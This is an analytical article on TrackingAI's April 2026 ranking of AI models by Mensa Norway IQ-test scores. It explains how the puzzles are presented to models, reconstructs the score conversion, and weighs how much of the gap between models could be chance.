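# The April 2026 TrackingAI Mensa ranking: Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 145

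## What did the April 2026 ranking report?

TrackingAI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives AI models the kind of IQ tests people take and publishes the scores. In spring 2026, the publisher Visual Capitalist ranked models by the site's April scores. xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) tied for first at 145. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came next at 141, with Meta's Muse Spark close behind. The highest score in the 2025 ranking was 135.

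An IQ score shows how a person's test result compares with other people's. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About one person in 740 scores 145 or higher, which is at least three standard deviations above the average. Mensa, an international society, admits people who score in the top 2% on a supervised test, which means about 131 or more on this scale. Its Norwegian branch also offers a public online test of 35 visual pattern puzzles. The ranking uses this online test as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, although its makers meant it for people.

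### The scores

Visual Capitalist published the ranking as a graphic, with a short text on its chart platform, Voronoi. The text reported that Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first at 145 (Voronoi, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), an article from May, repeated both scores and added Gemini's 141. *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026), a brief item on the minor news site Pulse, gave the same three scores and a much lower one, 97 for a model from the French company Mistral. The table lists these scores with each model's release date from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

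| Entry in the ranking | Developer | Score | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | xAI | 145 | 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) | OpenAI | 145 | 5 March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 141 | 19 February 2026 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | "closely" behind, no figure | 8 April 2026 |
| Mistral (version not named) | Mistral AI | 97 | n/a |

Four points separate first place from third in the April 2026 ranking, down from nine in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), published on 5 June 2025. The earlier ranking covered 24 models and put OpenAI's o3 first at 135, followed by Anthropic's Claude-4 Sonnet at 127 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 126. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Visual Capitalist called the crowding at the top the "biggest takeaway" of the 2026 ranking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field,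 also found the gap between top models shrinking across benchmarks generally.

Pulse drew two broader conclusions that the scores do not support. It took the rise from 135 to 145 as a sign of "exponential growth" in pattern recognition and logic, but two scores are not enough to show that growth is exponential. It also saw a widening gap between the leading models and the rest, citing Mistral's 97 as an example. The 2025 scores ranged from 135 down to 60, a spread of 75 points, while those in Pulse's item ranged from 145 down to 97, a spread of 48. The full ranking may include scores below 97, so these figures do not prove that the gap narrowed, but one low score is not enough to show that it widened.

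The 135 was the top score on a June 2025 list, but not the best of that year. By December, Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) listed one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 135 and another higher, so part of the ten-point rise between the two editions happened before 2026. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, from April 2025, gives o3 a score one point higher than the June list. TrackingAI reports the average of a model's seven most recent attempts, so a score can shift by a point or two without any change to the model.

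### Who ran the tests and who drew the chart

TrackingAI did the testing. According to Maxim Lott's author page at Reason magazine, he started in television journalism at ABC News, became supervising producer of the Fox Business show *Stossel*, and then moved with its host to "Stossel on Reason" as a senior producer. Columbia Journalism Review describes him as an executive producer at Stossel TV who also writes a newsletter, Maximum Truth.

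Before TrackingAI, Lott was best known for Election Betting Odds, a site that converts live betting odds into a percentage chance for each candidate. It began as code that collected the odds automatically, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that it has since drawn more than 25 million unique views without advertising. TrackingAI has a similar appeal because it reduces something most readers cannot judge for themselves, a language model's reasoning, to a number on a familiar scale. That helps to explain why the press reports its scores so widely, and it is a reason to look closely at how they are produced.

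TrackingAI uses two sets of puzzles. One is the public Mensa Norway test, and the other is a test that Lott wrote and keeps off the internet so that its questions can't be in any model's training data, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* explained when the second set was new. The April ranking uses only the public test. Press reports often describe a score from either test simply as "IQ", so anyone comparing the 145 with another TrackingAI score needs to check which test produced it.

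Visual Capitalist took the scores from TrackingAI and ran no tests of its own. It published them as a chart in "AI Week", a series sponsored by the business software company Terzo. Terzo makes none of the models in the table, and nothing suggests that the sponsorship affected the scores. Visual Capitalist chose the word "smartest" for the top models, although the test covers only one kind of visual puzzle. It acknowledged in its article that an IQ-style benchmark "captures only one slice of capability", a remark that VentureBeat repeated.

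The 2025 edition was worded more loosely, describing a score above 130 as "typically considered genius level". One person in 44 scores above 130, and psychologists who build IQ tests do not use "genius" as a category. The description still let the chart place o3 in a "genius range" that readers could picture.

The evidence for the ranking is one website's record of its own tests, and all the press accounts draw on it. Voronoi, VentureBeat and Pulse agree on the two scores of 145, but none of them tested a model, so their agreement shows only that they copied the figures correctly.

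VentureBeat's article is mainly about AI IQ, a separate site by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea that also assigns IQ figures to language models. AI IQ doesn't give models an IQ test. It estimates their IQ from their results on 12 existing AI benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics and programming. In May 2026, it placed Gemini 3.1 Pro near 131, ten points below TrackingAI's figure for the preview version. Both sites call their figures IQs, but the scales are different, so a model's figure on one cannot confirm or refute its figure on the other.

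### What the names mean

Each row in the ranking is labeled with a model and its setting, and the same model can score differently in another setting.

Grok is xAI's family of models, and 4.20 is a version number. Expert is one of the modes that users of the Grok app can pick. It makes the model reason for longer before it replies, where the Fast mode favours a quick answer. (The company has since changed its name. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 in July, the developer was SpaceXAI.)

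OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day. It presented GPT-5.4, the general-purpose model, as its most capable and efficient for professional work. GPT-5.4 Pro uses more computing power on each question to try to produce a better answer. In a technical post on Muse Spark, Meta listed GPT Pro and Google's Gemini Deep Think among the "extreme reasoning modes" of the leading models (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

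On TrackingAI, the label "(Vision)" means that the model received each puzzle as an image, as a person taking the test would. In a text entry, the model reads a written description of the puzzle instead. Grok-4.20 Expert Mode has no "(Vision)" label in the ranking, which suggests that it was a text entry. If so, the two leaders reached 145 on differently presented versions of the same test.

A vision entry tied for the top score in April 2026, which is the more surprising half of the result given the June 2025 list. That list's top ten were all text entries, and the two lowest of its 24 scores belonged to models working from images, GPT-4o (Vision) at 63 and Grok-3 Think (Vision) at 60. Six months later, Analytics Vidhya listed the vision version of GPT-5.2 Pro at 135, still behind the text version. Because these are different models, the comparison cannot separate gains in image recognition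 from gains in reasoning, but a model unable to make out the figures could not have scored this high.

Google uses the label "preview" for a model that it has opened to users and developers before declaring the version final. Google may still change the model, so the finished version could score differently. The entry is also for Gemini 3.1 Pro without the heavier Deep Think mode that Meta's post mentions, while the two leaders both ran in slower settings that allow longer reasoning. The four-point gap between them and Gemini may therefore reflect the choice of setting as well as the quality of the underlying models, which makes the ranking weaker evidence that xAI or OpenAI is ahead of Google than its order suggests.

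The name "Muse Spark" in the ranking also does not show which mode of the model TrackingAI tested. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit created in 2025, and Meta's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Meta described it as "small and fast by design", but it also has a "contemplating" mode, which runs several subordinate copies in parallel on parts of a task. Meta offered that mode as its answer to GPT Pro and Deep Think. If TrackingAI tested the ordinary mode, a place just behind Gemini is a stronger result than it looks. The ranking is consistent with Kahn's report on the launch, which found that Muse Spark was competitive with its rivals on Meta's own benchmark results but did not lead on all of them.

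### The date of the figures

The four leading models were all new. According to Epoch AI, they were released within fifty days of one another, from Grok 4.20 on 17 February to Muse Spark on 8 April. Newer models have since replaced all of them at the frontier. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 led TrackingAI's offline test, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announces a further generation.

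The best estimate for the date of the ranking's data is the middle of April 2026 or shortly after. The ranking includes Muse Spark, which TrackingAI could hardly have tested before Meta released it on 8 April, and Pulse dates the figures to April. No account of the ranking places Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, or GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, among the leaders. GPT-5.5 in particular would probably have ranked high. Its absence is weak evidence, since TrackingAI may need some days to test a new model and a newer model can score lower.

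A precise date would be useful because the site's scores change as new attempts replace old ones. In early April, days before Muse Spark came out, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported GPT-5.4 Pro alone at the top of the same public board, with a score of 150.

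## How is the test given to an AI, and what does 145 mean?

Mensa Norway offers its online test as practice for the supervised test that decides membership. Its *IQ Test* page gives visitors 25 minutes to solve 35 puzzles, or about 43 seconds each. The puzzles get harder, but every right answer earns one point. Finishing early does not raise the score. Wrong answers are not penalized, so Mensa Norway advises people to guess when they are unsure. The result is an IQ score between 85 and 145.

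Each puzzle is a matrix puzzle, a grid of figures with one missing, which the test-taker completes by finding the rule that governs the rows and columns. The British psychologist John Raven designed the first such test in 1936, according to *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a September article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). Mensa Norway's practice example has nine boxes, one of them empty, and six candidate shapes labelled A to F. All the shapes are black and each row repeats a single shape, so the rest of the row shows the answer. Harder puzzles of this type usually combine several rules.

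The online test is unofficial, and Mensa Norway warns that it does not replace a test given by Mensa or a licensed psychologist. The supervised version costs 500 kroner and is open to anyone over 16 (Mensa Norway, *IQ testing*). Mensa International hosts a copy of the online test, *Mensa IQ Challenge*, for "entertainment purposes only", and credits Olav Hoel Dørum with both the questions and the scoring. Neither organisation's test page describes the norm group, the sample of people whose results determine the IQ assigned to each raw score, so readers of the April ranking have to take the scale behind it largely on trust.

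### Putting a picture into words

TrackingAI gives a text version of the test to the models that Lott's *About TrackingAI* calls "verbal". This version dates from early 2024. Lott had tried picture puzzles on several models, and all of them failed. When he read GPT-4's answers, he noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly from a picture it had misread. To find out how much of the failure came from faulty reasoning and how much from misreading the pictures, he described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words. He tried to make each description precise enough for an intelligent blind person to draw the puzzle from it.

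A small invented puzzle shows what that involves. A person, or a vision model, would see something like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | ● | ○ ○ | ○ ○ ○ |
| **Middle** | □ | ■ ■ | □ □ □ |
| **Bottom** | △ | △ △ | ? |

The six options are:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| △ △ △ | ▲ ▲ | ▲ ▲ ▲ | ■ ■ ■ | ▲ | ● ● ● |

A text model would get a passage along these lines instead:

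> The puzzle is a three-by-three grid of boxes. From left to right, the boxes in the top row hold one black circle, two white circles and three white circles. The boxes in the middle row hold one white square, two black squares and three white squares. In the bottom row, the left box holds one white triangle, the middle box holds two white triangles and the right box is empty. Which option belongs in the empty box? A: three white triangles. B: two black triangles. C: three black triangles. D: three black squares. E: one black triangle. F: three black circles.

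The answer is C. Each row has only one kind of shape, so the missing shapes are triangles. The number of shapes rises from one to three across each row, so there are three triangles. Each row and each column has exactly one box with black shapes, and the bottom row and right-hand column don't have one yet, so the triangles must be black. Someone who gets the shape and number right but overlooks the color will choose A.

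Both versions require the same reasoning, but the text model has less to work out from the puzzle itself. Whoever wrote the description has already told the figures apart, counted them, named their shape and color, and decided which features are worth mentioning. That last choice hardly matters in this puzzle, which has few other features. It would matter more if the boxes held a single line that turned a little from one box to the next. The writer could describe the line as leaning right, then upright, then leaning left, or could give its angles as 45, 90 and 135 degrees, which would reduce the rule to simple addition. A blind person could draw the puzzle more accurately from the angles, so Lott's standard of precision probably favors the kind of description that makes some rules easier to find.

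Putting the puzzle into words also makes its columns harder to follow. The three boxes of a column, stacked in the picture, are described several clauses apart in the passage. Most people would need to draw the grid before they could solve the puzzle. The separation is probably less of a handicap for a language model, which can refer back to any part of the passage while it works.

### Working from the image

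A vision model gets no such help. It has to find the nine boxes and six options in the picture, tell the figures apart, count them and compare their shading before it can look for a rule. It then has to match its solution to the right letter. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even if the model finds the right rule.

For a long time this made a large difference. In April 2025, OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 on the text version of the Mensa Norway test and 86 on the vision version, CryptoSlate reported. That 36-point gap equals about twelve of the 35 puzzles, using the conversion below. CryptoSlate suggested that some ways of training a model on both images and text might make its reasoning less efficient.

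Poor visual perception is a simpler explanation, and later research supports it. *VRIQ* (2026), a study of how models that accept images handle visual puzzles, tested perception and reasoning separately. It traced about 56% of the failures to perception alone, only about 1% to reasoning alone, and the remaining 43% or so to both. The study does not settle what happened with o1 Pro, but it shows how much of the difficulty a verbal description can remove. According to Cohen's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024), researchers at the University of Southern California had the same idea as Lott and gave models text descriptions of visual puzzles to separate perception from reasoning.

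The text version therefore measures how well a model finds rules in material that a person has prepared for it. The vision version also measures how well the model perceives images, so it is closer to the test people take.

### The instructions a model receives

In its article on o3, CryptoSlate appears to have described the wrong instructions. It wrote that TrackingAI gives each model a statement and four possible responses, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and asks it to pick one and justify the choice in two to five sentences. That format doesn't fit a matrix puzzle, where the answer is one of six letters.

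The format does fit TrackingAI's other main project, which is giving models the Political Compass. The LessWrong post *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* explains that this popular online questionnaire consists of agree/disagree propositions. Lott's database of model answers lists the Political Compass Test and the IQ Test as separate quizzes, and CryptoSlate seems to have attached the political survey's instructions to the IQ scores. The exact wording of the IQ prompt remains unclear, which matters because a model's results can depend on the phrasing of the question and on whether the instructions encourage it to work step by step.

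According to CryptoSlate, when a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI repeats the question up to ten times and records the most recent successful response. This rule may well apply to both quizzes, since the database uses the same columns for both, including one for the number of tries. If the rule covers the puzzles too, a model seldom loses a point by failing to pick a letter. People who follow Mensa Norway's advice to guess don't lose points that way either, so the rule gives models little advantage.

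The database also records each answer in its own row, with its own date and time, which suggests that TrackingAI asks the puzzles one by one rather than as one continuous test.

### Seven attempts, one score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same puzzle correctly one time and wrongly the next. One common way to deal with this is to set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness, to zero. Researchers did this with a different intelligence test, in work described by PsyPost, a psychology news site. Another common way is to repeat the test and average the results, as TrackingAI does.

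网易 reported in September 2026 that TrackingAI tests more than 30 models every week. Each score is based on the average of a model's last seven attempts, so each new attempt replaces the oldest. Suppose a model gets 34, 33, 32, 33, 34, 32 and 33 puzzles right, an average of 33. If it then solves all 35, that result replaces the oldest 34 and the average rises to 33.14, which adds less than half a point to the model's IQ score.

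Averaging seven attempts makes it hard for a model to reach the top through one lucky run. If the attempts are independent, their average varies about 38% as much as a single attempt (1/√7). Averaging doesn't remove errors that a model repeats, so a vision model that always misreads the same figure will lose the same point in all seven attempts.

At one test a week, a new model needs seven weeks to complete its first set of seven. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, so unless TrackingAI tested it more often at first, its score in the April ranking came from only a few attempts and was less certain than those of older models. TrackingAI may have tested it more often, since Lott described an older version of the site as quizzing AIs "every day", although that may refer to the political questions.

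TrackingAI's averages also don't show how much a model's attempts differ. CryptoSlate pointed out in 2025 that the site published no standard deviations or confidence intervals with its scores. An average of 33 could come from seven attempts that each got 33 answers right, or from some perfect scores and some much lower ones.

### From right answers to an IQ figure

CryptoSlate also complained that TrackingAI had not explained how it converts answers into IQ scores. Reported results make it possible to work the conversion out. In Lott's first tests with verbal descriptions, in March 2024, GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, which gave it an IQ of 85. At the other end, 网易 reported that all 35 right gives 151. Between these two results lie 22 right answers and 66 IQ points, which is three points per answer. Thirteen answers at three points each make 39, so the scale has to start at 46 to reach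 85:

**IQ = 46 + 3 × number of right answers**

This formula is a reconstruction from reported scores, not a rule taken from Mensa Norway or TrackingAI. It fits the other known results well:

- 34 right answers give 148, the figure that 网易 reported.
- 6 right answers give 64, which 网易 gave as the score of one of the weakest models in Lott's early tests.
- Pure guessing among six options yields 35 ÷ 6, or about 5.8 right answers, and so an IQ of 63.5. Lott gave the same figure for a random guesser.
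- OpenAI's o1 got 25 right in September 2024, according to The Deep Dive. The formula gives 121, and 网易 put o1's score at just over 120.

The score limits of the official versions are also consistent with this. Mensa Norway's lowest score, 85, corresponds to 13 right answers and its highest, 145, to 33. Mensa International gives no score below 100 on its copy of the test, and 100 corresponds to exactly 18 right answers.

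Several of these checks are weaker than they look. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85 or above 145, so the figures of 63.5, 64, 148 and 151 all come from TrackingAI. Lott noticed that each question was worth three points near the bottom of Mensa Norway's range, and he continued at that rate below it. The agreement shows that TrackingAI uses three points per answer, but it does not prove that Mensa Norway does so throughout its range. The official conversion could differ by a point or two in the middle. That would not affect how to read TrackingAI's scores, which follow TrackingAI's rule.

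TrackingAI publishes averages, so it can report scores that the formula cannot produce from a single attempt. For example, nobody can score 141 in one attempt, because 31 right answers give 139 and 32 give 142. Nor can anyone score 150, the figure that CryptoSlate reported for GPT-5.4 Pro in early April 2026, because 34 right answers give 148 and 35 give 151.

A score of 145 means that a model got 33 of the 35 puzzles right on average. Over seven attempts, it answered 245 questions and got about 231 right, or 94%. The ranking shows only whole numbers, so the total could be 230, 231 or 232. Gemini's 141 corresponds to an average of about 31.7 right answers, or 221 to 222 over seven attempts. The four-point gap between Gemini and the leaders equals a little more than one puzzle per attempt.

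Mistral's 97 corresponds to 17 right answers, one fewer than the human average of 18. The two vision models at the bottom of the June 2025 list scored 63 and 60, no better than random guessing. Their scores show only that they could not interpret the pictures, and are not evidence of the very low intelligence that such scores would suggest in a person.

The published accounts of the April ranking don't show which two puzzles the leaders tended to miss. Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a chart on the site showing the percentage of vision models that answered each question correctly, but the accounts don't include its April results. By September 2026, according to 网易, almost every model could solve the first ten puzzles, while only five had solved number 35 and only two had solved number 33. The puzzles near the end are evidently hard for AI models too, though not in quite the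 order Mensa Norway intended. The April leaders probably lost most of their points there.

### How rare is 145?

Designers of IQ scales assume that people's results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025), a conference paper that uses TrackingAI's data, gives the formula for a score as IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean.

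Reversing the formula gives the rarity of a score. A score of 145 is 45 points above the mean, or 45 ÷ 15 = 3 standard deviations. On a normal curve, 0.135% of people score at least that high, which is about one person in 740 (1 ÷ 0.00135 ≈ 741). A score of 141 is 41 ÷ 15, or about 2.73, standard deviations above the mean, and 0.31% of people, or about one in 320, score at least that high. The table lists the rarity of other scores, calculated the same way, and the reconstructed number of right answers for each.

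| Right answers out of 35 | TrackingAI score | Score Mensa Norway would give a person | People at or above the TrackingAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 (average for guessing) | 63.5 | none | 99% |
| 13 | 85 | 85 | 84% |
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 28 | 130 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 31.7 (average only) | 141 | n/a | 1 in 319 |
| 33 | 145 | 145 | 1 in 741 |
| 34 | 148 | 145 | 1 in 1,455 |
| 35 | 151 | 145 | 1 in 2,968 |

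Each additional puzzle is worth three IQ points anywhere on the scale, but from 33 right answers onward it also makes the score about twice as rare. A model that goes from 33 right answers to 35 moves, on paper, from one person in 741 to one in nearly 3,000. Headlines that give the share of humanity a model has "beaten" therefore make small differences sound large.

The figures in the last column are calculated from the curve, not from a count of actual people. They hold only if Mensa Norway's scale matches the general population, and they are least reliable at the far end. A norm group of 1,000 people would contain, on average, one or two with an IQ of 145 or more. Test makers would need a group of about 3,000 to expect even one person at 151 or more. With so few people, one person's unusually lucky or unlucky result could shift the top of the scale.

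### Scores above 145

This is a good reason for a test to stop at 145, as Mensa Norway's does. A person who solves 33 of the 35 puzzles gets the same 145 as someone who solves them all. As 网易 explained, TrackingAI does not apply that limit to AI models and keeps adding points for each right answer, up to 151.

The extra points let TrackingAI distinguish a model that makes two mistakes from one that makes none. But 148 and 151 are not measured human IQs, because Mensa Norway gives no person those scores. TrackingAI got them by extending a straight line past the end of the official scale.

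The fair way to compare GPT-5.4 Pro with a person on this test is by the number of right answers, not by IQ score. A person who answers every question correctly gets 145, the highest score a human can get, while GPT-5.4 Pro got 150 with fewer right answers, an average of slightly more than 34. When its score stood at 150, CryptoSlate wrote that it had scored higher than 99.96% of human beings, and mentioned Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman as the kind of people often associated with such a score. That percentage is correct for an IQ of 150 on a normal curve, but no person can score 150 on this test.

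IQ tests designed for people are often imprecise at this level. According to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, an article about tests for the exceptionally gifted, the difference between an IQ of 145 and 150 may be only one or two questions. On TrackingAI's scale, five points correspond to one and two-thirds questions.

The test has 35 questions, and answering all of them correctly gives 151 on TrackingAI's version, the highest possible score. Two models had reached it by September 2026. Jaš overlooked this limit in a paper that extends the upward trend in Mensa Norway scores in a straight line and arrives at 170 for September 2026, which would take more than 41 right answers.

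In April 2026, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145, the highest score Mensa Norway reports for a person. TrackingAI's scale goes higher, and both models were two puzzles short of its maximum.

### How a model's test differs from a person's

The most obvious difference is that people have a time limit and the models, as far as the published accounts show, do not. Mensa Norway gives people 25 minutes, and many would presumably solve more of the later puzzles with more time. CryptoSlate listed "unlimited processing speed" among the conditions that blur the comparison with human thinking. Both April leaders also ran in settings that allow them to reason for longer. Mensa Norway's conversion from right answers to IQ applies to people who take the timed test, so 33 right answers without a time limit is a lesser achievement than 33 in 25 minutes.

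Some models might finish within 25 minutes even without a time limit, because they may read and reason through a great deal of text in the time a person needs for one puzzle. Without published times for each attempt, we cannot tell how many points the missing limit adds to a score.

Repeated attempts can also make a high score harder to get. A person's score usually comes from one sitting, and luck can raise it, since each blind guess has a one-in-six chance of adding three IQ points. Mensa International also notes that people often get different results on the same test, for instance because they are tired or hungry. A model with a full set of attempts is listed at 145 only if it averages 33 right answers over all seven, which some people who score 145 once would not manage.

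People can take the online test as often as they like, and they can remember puzzles or look for the answers between attempts. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so the seven attempts don't necessarily give it any practice. But it may have seen the puzzles during training, so Lott also keeps a second, private set.

The verbal descriptions are the hardest difference to allow for. Mensa Norway set its scale for people who look at pictures. Someone solving the same puzzles from Lott's descriptions would not have to identify any figures, but would have to imagine or draw every grid, and might well run out of time. The ordinary scale can't be used to convert 33 right answers under those conditions into an IQ. To do that, a researcher would have to test a large sample of people using the descriptions. A vision entry such as GPT-5.4 Pro's at least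 uses the same material that a person sees. For a text entry, which Grok-4.20's appears to be, 145 is the IQ that a person would get for solving 33 of the original picture puzzles.

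## Were the two leaders really tied, and really first?

OpenAI probably had a score above 145 on the public test in April 2026, but the text entry with that score was missing from the ranking. Press accounts had already reported scores on the same test of 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro around 4 April 2026. If either score had been listed, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision) would have tied for second place at best.

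### The missing 147 and 150

Analytics Vidhya reported the 147 in a list dated 20 December 2025. Mordi, writing for the site Aigazine, reported the same figure and the same next three scores: 141 for both GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and 137 for Grok-4 Expert Mode. This suggests that both copied the same board, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 147, the best score of December, makes the gains of early 2026 look much smaller. GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 was only three points higher, which is one more right answer per attempt, and the 145 that topped the April ranking was two points lower. CryptoSlate compared the 150 with o3's earlier 136 instead, and wrote that a jump of this size "suggests acceleration rather than drift".

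Neither 147 nor 150 leads the ranking, perhaps because the rolling averages fell, the ranking shows a different entry for the same model, or someone left the higher entries out.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain a fall in GPT-5.4 Pro's average from 150 to 145 within a few weeks. An average of 150 over seven attempts means two or three wrong answers out of 245, while 145 means at least thirteen. The new attempts would therefore have needed at least ten wrong answers between them, after the model had made no more than three mistakes in the previous seven attempts. Such a fall would be plausible only if the model, or the way TrackingAI ran it, had changed.

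Separate text and vision entries fit the figures better. CryptoSlate's 150 belongs to "GPT-5.4 Pro", while the 145 belongs to "GPT-5.4 Pro (Vision)". Mr Branding's *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025), a blog's repost of an article from Digital Information World, has a June 2025 table that lists seven models with both text and vision scores. The December list has three more. In all ten pairs the vision entry scored lower, by between 12 and 49 points. In June, o3 scored 133 from text and 86 from images. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 147 from text and 135 from images. A text score of 150 and a vision score of 145 would continue that pattern, though with a smaller gap than any of the ten.

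This explains how both figures can be right, but not why the ranking omits the higher one, a text entry at 150 that would have come first. Visual Capitalist had no general rule against mixing text and vision entries, since its 2025 edition ranked them together. Perhaps its designers chose one entry per model in 2026, or TrackingAI had taken the text entry down by the time they collected the data. No published account confirms either explanation. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) reported only that the two models share the highest score "in this ranking", which would be true in either case.

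GPT-5.2 Pro's absence has a simpler explanation. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so a list of current models would omit it. TrackingAI may also remove old models itself. When 网易 described the board in September 2026, it named two models at 151 and then two at 145. It mentioned neither of the older Pro models, although a score of 147 or 150 would have ranked between those pairs. This is only a hint, because 网易 did not print the whole board.

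The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that GPT-5.4 Pro was missing a text entry and that GPT-5.2 Pro had been retired. If so, the tie is between a vision score for GPT-5.4 Pro and what is apparently a text score for Grok-4.20. OpenAI's best text entry had scored five points higher. No account gives a vision score for Grok-4.20, so these reports can't show how the two models compare on images.

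### How much of the gap could be luck?

Nine right answers out of 245, about 231 against 222, separate the leaders from Gemini.

To estimate how much of that gap could be luck, suppose that all the puzzles are equally hard, so that a model has the same chance *p* of solving each one. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error that luck introduces, is then:

**standard error = 3 × √(245 × p × (1 − p)) ÷ 7**

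The square root gives the typical variation in the total number of right answers. Dividing by seven converts it to answers per attempt, and multiplying by three converts that to IQ points. The standard error is about 1.6 points for the leaders, whose *p* is 231 ÷ 245, or 0.943, and about 2.0 points for Gemini, whose *p* is 0.906. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 2.5 points.

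The four-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about two standard errors, which would happen by luck about one time in twenty. By that standard, the ranking does not establish that the leaders were better than Gemini even on this test.

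The tie is just as uncertain. The standard error of the difference between two models scoring around 145 is about 2.2 points, so one could be four points better in the long run and still tie with the other. Rounding can also hide a small difference.

The five-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 and Grok-4.20's 145 is stronger evidence of a difference. By the same calculation, it is about three standard errors, because chance has little effect on the score of a model that makes only two or three mistakes in 245 questions. But the two scores come from different weeks, and the formula is less accurate so close to a perfect score.

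Lott took account of chance in his early tests. In March 2024, he gave each model the test twice "to reduce variance" (*AIs ranked by IQ*, 2024). By the formula above, GPT-4's score of 85 from two attempts had a standard error of about six points, and seven attempts would have cut that to about three. Lott also simulated a million random guessers and published the share of them that each model beat. This was useful when several models were scoring close to guessing level, but it cannot help rank models that solve more than 30 puzzles. For those, readers need to know how much each model's score varies between attempts. As of April 2025, TrackingAI published no such figures, although it should be able to calculate them from its stored answers.

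### Why a few hard puzzles decide the order

The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, and a strong model rarely misses the early ones, which changes how to interpret the standard error.

The table shows three imaginary models that all average 33 right answers, so they all score 145. They differ only in which puzzles they miss.

| How the model gets 33 out of 35 | Typical variation in one attempt | Standard error over seven attempts |
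|---|---|---|
| Has a 94% chance on every puzzle | 4.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Always solves 31 and has an even chance on the other four | 3.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Always solves the same 33 and never the other two | 0 | 0 |

The more a model's mistakes cluster on a few puzzles, the less its score changes from one attempt to the next. If each answer is independent of the others, luck should therefore add at most the 2.5 points calculated above to the difference between the leaders and Gemini. The true figure is probably lower, and TrackingAI might find the gap again if it repeated the seven attempts.

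Even a repeatable gap could depend on just two puzzles. If the leaders solved one late puzzle every time and Gemini never did, that would account for seven of the nine answers. Solving one other puzzle two more times than Gemini would account for the rest. All three models could have identical results on the remaining 33. 网易 similarly wrote in September that the differences among the board's top models came from the last few hard puzzles.

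Seven attempts at the same 35 puzzles also provide less information than one attempt at 245 different ones. If a model cannot find the rule in puzzle 33, asking it seven times shows that it fails consistently, but not how it would do on other puzzles of the same difficulty. For judging which model is better at matrix puzzles in general, the sample is only 35 questions, and the standard error of the difference rises from 2.5 points to about 6.6. The real figure would be somewhat smaller, because all the models take the same test and tend to miss the same puzzles, but it could easily exceed four points. Another equally good set of 35 puzzles might have put Gemini first.

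### How far one model's score moves

Older scores can help check these calculations, because several outlets reported results for the same models at different times. The table gives the public-test text scores reported by CryptoSlate in April 2025, Voronoi on 5 June, Mr Branding on 13 June and Analytics Vidhya in December.

| Model | April 2025 | 5 June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
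| o3 | 136 | 135 | 133 | n/a |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | n/a | 127 | 118 | n/a |
| o1 Pro | 122 | n/a | 102 | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 95 | n/a | 91 | 109 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | n/a | 107 | 107 |

The decline in o3's score from 136 to 133 equals one puzzle per attempt, which could easily be luck, and o3 stayed in first place throughout. The ranks below it changed more. Claude-4 Sonnet was second with 127 in the list published on 5 June, but joint fifth with 118 in the list published eight days later, a drop of three correct answers per attempt. The data may have been collected more than eight days apart, but the two lists published that month differed on which company was closest to OpenAI.

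o1 Pro lost 20 points between April and June. That is more than four standard errors, even if all the puzzles were equally hard, so luck cannot explain it. Something must have changed, such as the model OpenAI served under that name, the settings, or how TrackingAI asked the questions or read the answers. The same may apply to GPT-4o, which gained 18 points between June and December. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so two scores under one name can belong to different versions.

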